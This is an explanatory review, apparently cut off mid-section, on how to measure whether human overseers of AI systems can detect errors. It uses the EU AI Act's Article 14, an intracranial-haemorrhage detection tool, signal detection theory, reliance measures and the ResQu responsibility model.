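# Measuring whether human overseers understand the AI systems they approve

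## What must someone who approves an AI system understand?

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning particular people to watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers, lenders and public authorities use AI in decisions that can do serious harm, and lawmakers and companies rely on overseers to catch errors that engineering and testing missed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Effective oversight therefore depends on the overseer's ability to tell a failing system from a working one. That ability varies with the person, the task and the working conditions, and researchers can measure it.

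A hospital might use a tool to look for bleeding inside the skull in head CT scans. When the tool finds something suspicious, it flags the scan, marks the region and gives a probability score. A radiologist reads the scan and accepts or rejects the flag. This is output approval, a decision about a single result. A hospital committee handles system approval, deciding whether radiologists may use the tool at all, on which patients, and whether it stays in use after a software update.

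The two decisions require different knowledge. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), for example, evaluated RAPID ICH, a commercial tool, on consecutive emergency patients. The tool caught 87.3% of the bleeds and correctly passed 74% of the scans without one, both worse than the figures in its clearances from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. It missed eight bleeds and raised 203 false flags, which implies that only about one flag in five marked a real bleed. A committee needs to know these figures for its own patients, because those in the clearances did not hold for the patients in this study.

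The radiologist needs to know what causes the false flags. In 71 cases it was thickening of the membrane around the brain, in 58 it was harmless calcium deposits, and in 24 it was a tumour or the traces of surgery. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) gives a similar list for 101 false flags, and thickened membrane was again the most common cause. A radiologist who knows this list can look again where these features appear. But someone who rejects false flags one scan at a time may not notice that the rate has risen since the last update.

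Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's work real-time oversight and the committee's work systemic oversight, and they add a compliance layer of regulators and compliance officers. In practice, the systemic and compliance layers may provide little oversight. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) reports that radiology tools commonly run without monitoring once a hospital has installed them, so individual users have to decide which outputs to trust.

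### Five abilities in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, lists what an overseer of a high-risk system should be able to do. Most diagnostic-imaging software falls into that class, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, though the duties reach medical devices only in August 2028. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must come to its deployer (the body that uses it) in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

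- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or override its output;
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

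For the radiologist, interpreting the output includes knowing what a probability score of 0.6 means on this particular tool and what the absence of a flag means. The absence of a flag is also an output, and it is wrong if the patient is bleeding.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the list uneven. It includes a stop button, which is concrete, alongside "understanding" the system's limitations, which could mean almost anything. It also does not mention the system's input, although an overseer who cannot tell that a scan is blurred or incomplete will misjudge the tool's output. They also find it odd that automation bias is the only psychological hazard listed, since exhaustion, lack of motivation and other biases threaten oversight too.

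Still, automation bias deserves its prominence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts. Even a diligent overseer can develop it. A radiologist whose tool has been right about the last five hundred unflagged scans has a good reason to spend the next minute on something else, and Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely when a system performs well. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The Act refers to remaining aware of the tendency, but resisting it is a separate and harder task.

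### Knowing, recognising and acting

The five abilities combine knowing how a system fails, recognizing a failure in the case at hand, and having the power and will to act on it. A person can have some of these without the others. A radiologist may know that the tool mistakes thickened membrane for blood and still accept a false flag of this kind at four in the morning with thirty scans waiting. Another, who knows nothing about the tool, may reject the same flag because they read the scan before looking at the output. A third may see the error but let it stand because rejecting a flag means writing a report.

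Sterz and colleagues give a more systematic account, in which a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. It includes both general knowledge of how the tool fails and the ability to recognize a failure on the screen. It is useful to measure these separately, because a written exam can test general knowledge, but testing recognition requires actual cases. Gaube and colleagues further specify that an overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant cue in it, and interpret that cue correctly. A radiologist who misses an error because the display hides the confidence score needs a better display, while one who saw the score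 but misread it needs training.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a decision that the workplace ignores by default. An override would also be a pseudo-option if it reached the emergency team after they had acted on the flag. The committee may also lack causal power if its contract with the vendor leaves it no practical way to withdraw the tool.

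Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. People lose it when they are severely sleep-deprived, or when the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Conflicting duties and dull work probably undermine these intentions more than bad faith does. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Participants who oversaw an AI grader of student tests often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They would probably struggle to keep it up for a year.

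Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their four conditions because a competent person is simply someone more likely to meet them. They also deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in any given setting, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts. This is reasonable for a definition, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone deciding whether a particular radiologist is fit to oversee a particular tool.

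### What effective oversight could mean

How much an overseer needs to understand also depends on the purpose of the oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding meanings of "effective" oversight.

Handover is the least demanding. The human takes over when the system breaks down or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if the images never arrive at the tool's server, the radiologist reads the scans unaided. This takes enough awareness of the situation to notice that the tool isn't working, and enough skill to do the job alone.

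Detecting errors requires more of the radiologist, because the tool is still running and its wrong outputs look much like its right ones. The radiologist has to identify what the tool flagged wrongly and what it missed, and decide whether to override it.

The most demanding meaning is synergy, where human and system together perform better than either alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means the overseer accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones well enough to achieve that result. Oversight in this sense must also limit the harm overseers do by interfering with correct outputs.

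Radiologists and AI tools could read head scans better together than either does alone, because they miss different bleeds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) covered 3,902 examinations, with 176 confirmed bleeds. At least one algorithm detected eight bleeds that both radiologists missed, and people could often dismiss the algorithms' false flags easily. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, the tool flagged six of the twelve bleeds that residents had missed. But these counts show only that improvement is possible. To achieve it, a radiologist has to accept a flag that contradicts their own reading when the flag is right, and still reject such flags when they are wrong. With RAPID ICH, about four in five such flags would have been wrong.

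Who passes depends on how understanding is defined. A radiologist who rejected every flag from an AI tool would score well if error detection meant only catching false flags, but would also dismiss real bleeds that only the tool had found. A useful measure of oversight must count wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

### The moral crumple zone

Another reason to measure overseers' understanding is fairness to them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

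Her examples are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

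Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died, and American news coverage focused on the pilots.

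Elish does not deny that these people made mistakes, but she objects that the public story left out the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do. The operator is not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story broke, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish draws on a handful of famous cases, so her work describes a pattern but does not establish how common it is.

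Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for mitigating a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to that risk. Suppose a hospital puts a radiologist in charge of an AI tool that reads CT scans, but never finds out whether the radiologist can spot its errors. If a patient with a missed bleed dies, the hospital can blame the radiologist but won't know whether the blame is deserved. Testing the radiologist beforehand would have answered part of that question, and might have led the hospital to change the display, the workload or the tool.

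Measurement can also make blame less fair. If the radiologist passed a test on easy scans in a quiet room, they will look more at fault for missing something on a busy night shift. Test conditions therefore matter as much for fairness as for accuracy.

### Certificates, confidence and signatures

Organisations usually keep some record to show that their overseers are competent, most often a training certificate. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) imagine an auditor's checklist that includes whether the overseer has received adequate training. The auditor can tick this item without learning whether the overseer detects faulty outputs. Testing this by watching overseers work on cases that include such outputs takes more time and expertise than a checklist, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change.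 Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods. The effort involved is a good reason to test selectively, but not to treat course attendance as evidence of skill.

Certification of the machine has a similar gap. Under the rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets the specified time to take control, and no certificate covers a failure that arises between the autopilot and the pilot.

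Long experience is better evidence of understanding than a course, but still weaker than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The AI was simulated and erred often, so the figures do not transfer directly to a hospital, but any committee would have approved these radiologists on their credentials.

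Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. An overseer's own sense of understanding the tool is also unreliable evidence. Someone who misses an error usually does not notice, so the cases that should lower their confidence do not, unless somebody else checks and tells them.

A signature is even weaker evidence, because it records that a person approved an output but not whether they examined it. In the figures for RAPID ICH, the tool left roughly 590 scans unflagged, and all but eight of these were free of bleeding. A radiologist who approved all of them without opening the images would have been correct on about 99% of them, but would have missed every bleed that the tool missed.

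## How can an overseer's ability to catch errors be scored?

The easiest figures to collect about an overseer are how often they agree with the AI system and how often they override it, but neither shows whether they rejected the right outputs. An overseer who never overrides the system seems to be approving everything without checking, so a few regular overrides can be mistaken for evidence that the overseer is paying attention.

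Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 of them wrong. Two overseers each check all 1,000 answers and override 40. Because each question has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer corrects it, and overriding a right answer introduces an error.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 50) | 30 | 2 |
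| Correct outputs overridden (of 950) | 10 | 38 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers at the end | 30 | 86 |

Overseer A cuts the errors from 50 to 30, while B raises them to 86, so the organisation would do better without B. Yet both agree with the AI 96% of the time, and a manager reading the log would rate them as equals. Forty overrides could leave anywhere from 10 to 90 errors, depending on which decisions are overridden.

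Accuracy is a better guide, but it gives a high score to overseers who check nothing. In this example, someone who accepts every output scores 95%, while A, who does the job well, scores only 97%. Rejecting every output would earn a perfect hit rate, so a fair measure has to combine the hit rate with the false-alarm rate.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory does this. It is a standard tool of experimental psychology for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or whether a witness has seen a face before. In oversight, the "signal" is a fault in the AI's output, and each decision has one of four outcomes:

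- a hit, when the overseer rejects a wrong output;
- a miss, when they accept a wrong output;
- a false alarm, when they reject a correct output;
- a correct acceptance, when they accept a correct output.

The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer an impression of how faulty it is. These impressions vary even among equally sound outputs. Impressions of correct outputs form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong outputs form a second, usually further toward the faulty end of the scale. Where the curves overlap, a correct output can look worse than a wrong one. The overseer sets a cutoff and rejects any output that looks worse than that. The hit rate is the share of the wrong-output curve beyond the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the correct-output curve beyond it.

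From these two rates one can work back to the curves. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

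c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.011) is about −2.31, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 1.0. A can tell wrong outputs from correct ones quite well but wants fairly strong evidence before rejecting one. For B, the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. B's overrides are as unrelated to the AI's errors as if B had picked the 40 cases at random. B's c is about 1.75, which only means that B rarely rejects anything.

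*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows how the percentage of correct answers can mislead. Two people try to recognise 25 faces they have seen before among 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. Their memories are equally good, but the second person is readier to say "old". Similarly, an overseer who rejects too freely could score lower without being any worse at spotting faults.

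There is a practical snag. If an overseer catches every error in a short test, the hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend for tests of people who check AI work, is to add one half to each count and one to each total:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (wrong outputs + 1)

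corrected false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (correct outputs + 1)

The correction barely affects A, whose d′ falls from 2.56 to 2.54, but it has a large effect in a small test. A perfect score on 5 wrong and 10 correct outputs gives a d′ of 3.1, while one on 50 wrong and 100 correct outputs gives 4.9. Scores near the top of the scale are therefore hard to compare between tests of different lengths, and the choice of pass mark depends on the number of planted errors.

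The formulas also assume that the two curves have the same spread. If they don't, d′ may change when the overseer merely becomes more cautious. One pair of rates isn't enough to check this assumption, but a tester can get several pairs by asking overseers to rate how likely each output is to be wrong and treating each level of the rating as a separate cutoff.

### Where the cutoff should be

A higher d′ is always better, but there is no criterion that suits every job. The best one depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Signal detection theory expresses it as a likelihood ratio, β. This is how many times more likely an impression must be to come from a wrong output than from a correct one before the overseer should reject:

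β* = [P(correct) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(V<sub>accept</sub> + C<sub>false alarm</sub>) ÷ (V<sub>hit</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)]

Here P is the share of outputs that are correct or the share that are wrong, V is the value of each right decision (accepting a correct output or rejecting a wrong one), and C is the loss from each mistake. If the curves have equal spread, the best criterion is c* = ln β* ÷ d′.

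Rare errors make the first bracket large and push the cutoff up, so that the overseer should demand more evidence. Costly misses make the second bracket small and pull it down. For an overseer with A's sensitivity, the effect is large:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β* | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | equal | 19 | 1.15 | 55% | 0.8% |
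| 1% | equal | 99 | 1.79 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 19 times as bad | 1 | 0 | 90% | 10% |

In the middle row, only one output in a hundred is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A perfectly rational overseer who is good at spotting errors should then let 70% of the wrong outputs pass, though real people may not respond to rare errors this way. In the last row, the overseer catches 45 of the 50 errors but also spoils 95 correct outputs. This leaves 100 wrong answers, twice as many as the AI alone would produce. It is still the right policy because a miss here is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1, the total harm is 190, compared with 390 at A's actual cutoff and 950 with no overseer. The number of final errors worked well enough to separate A from B, but it is a poor score when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

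About four in five flags from the head-scan tool RAPID ICH were wrong, but only about one in seventy of the scans it left unflagged had a bleed. If both kinds of mistake by the radiologist mattered equally, the best β would be about 0.25 for flags and about 73 for unflagged scans. A radiologist should therefore reject flags readily and accept unflagged scans unless something looks clearly wrong, though the harm from a missed bleed is a reason to use a lower cutoff on unflagged scans. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, say more generally that a person aided by an alarm should use one cutoff when it sounds and another when it is silent. They add that the two responses are somewhat independent and depend on different factors. It makes sense, then, to score flags and unflagged scans separately, because a single d′ for the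 tool would average two rather different skills.

### The same accuracy with a different criterion

A system's design can shift people's criterion without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words that contained misleading cues and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, shown alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation, a design Benk and Miller call "hypothesis-driven". Everyone did ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without.

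Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with the control group, it was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, by 0.34 with an explanation added, and by 0.21 with the exploration tool added. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present. In the hypothesis-driven group, the criterion was only 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. Those participants took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for participants given a plain recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

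Benk and Miller open with the example of identifying a suspect. In that task, the lower criterion would have meant more false accusations and fewer missed culprits at the same overall accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, the designs would have looked equally good.

The study does not measure oversight directly. The signal was a theme in the words, so a lower criterion means that participants were more willing to say the theme was present, whatever the AI had recommended. It doesn't show that they let more of the AI's errors through. The shifts are also modest. The tests compare each design with the control group, and the plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven design are only 0.10 apart. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the finding about knowledge may not apply to experienced radiologists, for example.

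### The case for signal detection, and its limits

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, make the most direct case for scoring oversight with signal detection theory. They start from the premise that overseers must detect errors reliably. The theory separates two reasons why overseers might fail: low sensitivity to errors, and being too ready or too reluctant to report them. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one.

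Separating criterion from sensitivity is useful because problems with each need different remedies. The radiologist who sees an error may let it stand because rejecting a flag means writing a report. This is a problem with the criterion, so more training in how the tool fails would do little, but a shorter form might help a lot. A colleague who cannot tell thickened membrane from blood has a problem with sensitivity, and telling them to be more vigilant would only produce more false alarms. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, apply this distinction by including true but surprising statements alongside false ones and requiring candidates to leave the true ones alone.

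Scoring an overseer requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is easy with planted errors and word puzzles, but harder with real cases. A later scan may show whether a patient was bleeding, but nobody finds out whether a rejected job applicant would have done well. If the answer key contains mistakes, an overseer who judges those cases correctly will lose marks.

Whether a decision counts as unfair also depends on the chosen standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge. If fairness in an AI that screens job applications means treating similar applicants alike, an overseer can judge a single rejection unfair. If it means equal selection rates for men and women, the overseer would have to judge batches of decisions, because no single rejection is fair or unfair by itself. An overseer could therefore get a high d′ under one standard and a low d′ under the other for the same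 set of decisions.

Overseers must also respond correctly to the errors they detect. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task and intervention as a separate requirement. In the example of A and B, rejecting a wrong "yes" automatically gives the right "no", but in most work an overseer can catch an error without correcting it. A doctor may rightly reject the dose that an AI recommends and then prescribe another wrong dose. This would count as a hit, even though the patient would be no better off. When there are more than two possible answers, a test needs a second score for what the overseer does after rejecting the output.

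### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have developed their own scores. The most influential definition comes from Schemmer and colleagues, for whom appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. That is close to sensitivity, but their measures start from a different place. The person answers first without help, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is among the studies that use the resulting pair of scores, and the paper describes them as two dimensions of one framework:

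- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, the share in which they switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Participants give a first answer before they see the AI's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that an experimenter who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the person followed the AI or would have reached that answer anyway. For example, a radiologist who would have seen the bleed without the tool is not relying on it when they agree with its flag.

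These scores, however, ignore the cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose that an AI gives 50 wrong answers. A person working alone would get 20 of these cases right, and sticks to their own answer in 18 of them, so their relative self-reliance is 0.90. In the other 30 cases they make the same error as the AI and accept its output, so their hit rate is 18 out of 50, or 0.36. Relative self-reliance is the relevant score for a researcher studying how people respond to advice. An organisation that appoints overseers should care more about the hit rate, because it also counts the errors that the person shares with the AI, which matter just as much to a patient.

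Researchers do not agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views. Ten studies took the traditional view and measured only whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Ten used measures in the style of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third approach, called "dominance". Twenty studies tested novices, and 20 used a procedure with more than one step, such as asking for an answer before and after the advice. Many overseers at work see the AI's output from the start, so they could rely on it quite differently.

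A single combined reliance score has the same problem as percentages, because when an AI is usually right, people can improve their score just by accepting more of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

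*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of over-reliance lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. If a person cannot tell good advice from bad, and the AI is a much better judge than they are, their best policy is to accept everything. The usual definition would still count each wrong output they accept as over-reliance. The paper instead separates two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell good advice from bad. These correspond roughly to a badly placed criterion and low sensitivity.

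### Human alone, AI alone, and both together

These scores don't establish whether the overseer is worth having. That requires comparing the results of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Overseer A raises accuracy from the AI's 95% to 97%, but if A would have scored 98% unaided, removing the AI would improve accuracy.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison across ten datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. Advice made people about 5 percentage points more accurate when it was correct and about 5 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so its advice improved accuracy overall.

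They also analysed how people handled advice that contradicted their first answer. The terms are reversed here, so a "hit" means following correct advice. People followed correct contrary advice only 34% of the time, and wrong contrary advice 20% of the time. Taken at face value, these pooled rates give a poor d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were generally reluctant to change their minds. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than chance. Those people could have improved just by taking more advice, without any better judgement.

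Berger and colleagues propose a different arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A model based on signal detection correctly predicted which arrangement would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is decent evidence that sensitivity and criterion capture most of what matters here.

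But the more accurate arrangement was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, whereas people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed errors do. Comparing accuracy treats all errors alike, so it can complement the hit rate but not replace it.

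### How much of the outcome is the human's?

A person may have the final say over every decision and still have almost no influence on the results, because they nearly always do what the system recommends. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) call the duties assigned to a person their role responsibility, and their actual contribution to outcomes their causal responsibility. The ResQu model quantifies causal responsibility.

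It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the system's output and X the human's decision. If the human makes the final choice, their share is:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the human's decision once the system's output is known. If the human always follows the system, none remains and the share is 0. If the human's decisions are statistically independent of the output, the share is 1.

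In a laboratory test of the model, 60 students in Tel Aviv played factory quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, helped by a red or green light from a classification system. The experimenters set the sensitivity of both the students and the system at either 1 or 2.3, and compared the share an ideal user would have with the share the students actually took.

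| Human d′ | System d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except when weak inspectors used a strong system. An ideal user would then have contributed 12%, but the students contributed 46%. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. A larger human share therefore does not indicate better oversight.

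ResQu also doesn't distinguish A from B, because it uses the system's output and the human's decision but not the truth. If the AI answers "yes" half the time, and each overseer's 40 overrides are split evenly between its "yes" and "no" answers, the human share is about 24% for both overseers. An overseer who tossed a coin for every case would score 100%. Because ResQu measures influence, competence has to be measured separately.

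Influence matters a good deal for accountability. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies targets and needs a human's approval to fire. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. If the system is much better at the task than the operator, or supplies all the operator's information, the operator contributes little, whatever their formal authority. Blaming them in full for a bad outcome would make them a moral crumple zone. However, the model's figure is an average over many decisions, and the model assumes that the system and the person stay the same over time. Fatigue, learning and software updates all violate that assumption.

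An inquiry after an accident usually concerns a single decision. For this, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two further measures. One estimates how much the person's own observations, as opposed to the system's, should have shaped their view of the situation. The other asks how reasonable their action was given what they knew, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action. If U is the expected value of an action, then:

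Reasonableness = e^U(action taken) ÷ e^U(best action)

The best choice scores 1, and a choice that is worse by one unit of value scores 0.37. The score depends heavily on the size of the unit. If the inquiry counts harm in units a tenth as large, the worse choice scores less than 0.0001. Whoever uses the measure would have to fix the scale before looking at the case, because otherwise they could make almost any decision look reasonable or reckless.

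An inquiry would also need to know the overseer's hit rate. Overseer A misses two in five wrong outputs even when doing the job well, so a single miss is weak evidence that A was negligent. If the organisation knew this rate when it appointed A, it accepted that A would miss that share of wrong outputs.

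## Can people predict what an AI system will do after seeing its explanations?

Hit rates and d′ measure what overseers do with a system's outputs, but not what they know about the system. A committee deciding whether to approve a system needs that knowledge because it has to judge how the system will behave on new cases. Developers often try to provide it by attaching explanations to the system's outputs. Researchers can test whether these explanations help by asking people to predict what the system will do.

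### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's AI model refuses someone a loan. An explanation of the refusal usually takes one of four forms:

- Feature weights show how much each fact about the applicant counted for or against them. A method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the credit for the output among the facts by a rule from game theory. For images, the weights usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.
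- Examples show similar applicants, or the training cases that most influenced the output.
- Counterfactuals show a change that would have reversed the decision, such as smaller debts.
- Written reasons are a language model's own account of its answer. The model produces them either step by step before answering or afterwards as a justification.

LIME's weights describe the model's behaviour only for inputs close to one applicant's, so they may not hold for the next applicant. Written reasons are more text from the same model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) cites earlier evidence that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They could still be useful if they helped people predict the model's next answer.

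### Simulation tests

Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of simulation test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Either test can assess any kind of explanation.

The bank's model might subtract twice an applicant's debts from their income and approve the loan if at least €20,000 remains. An applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €15,000 would have €10,000 left, so the model would refuse. In a forward test, a loan officer would have to predict this refusal from the income and the debts. In a counterfactual test, the officer would know about the refusal and predict the decision if the debts were smaller. The model would still refuse if the debts were €12,000 but would approve if they were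 €8,000. An officer who had learned only that debts count against applicants might expect approval in both cases.

These tests are easy to design badly. If the bank's model is right 95% of the time, an officer who judges applicants perfectly but knows nothing about the model can score 95% by predicting the right answer for every applicant. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that half of the model's outputs were wrong. They also kept the explained cases separate from the forward test cases, since an explanation can reveal the output. Because people learn from examples alone, Hase and Bansal measured participants' accuracy before and after adding explanations to the same examples.

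### Early results

The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who made 2,166 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people as earning more or less than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% of those for income. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations. It groups the same predictions first by type of data and then by type of test. "Anchor" is a method that gives rules under which the output will very probably stay the same, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

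| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar examples | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Counterfactuals | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were wide, at roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods could still help. But the study gives no reason to assume they do, and showing people every kind of explanation at once brought no clear benefit.

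One test item shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model had rated a film review positive, and the Anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary". The explanation covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so people could not use it to predict that the model would change its rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were correct.

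People predict a system's behavior better when it is very simple and they can see all of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and model predictions. The researchers varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, and whether people could see the weights.

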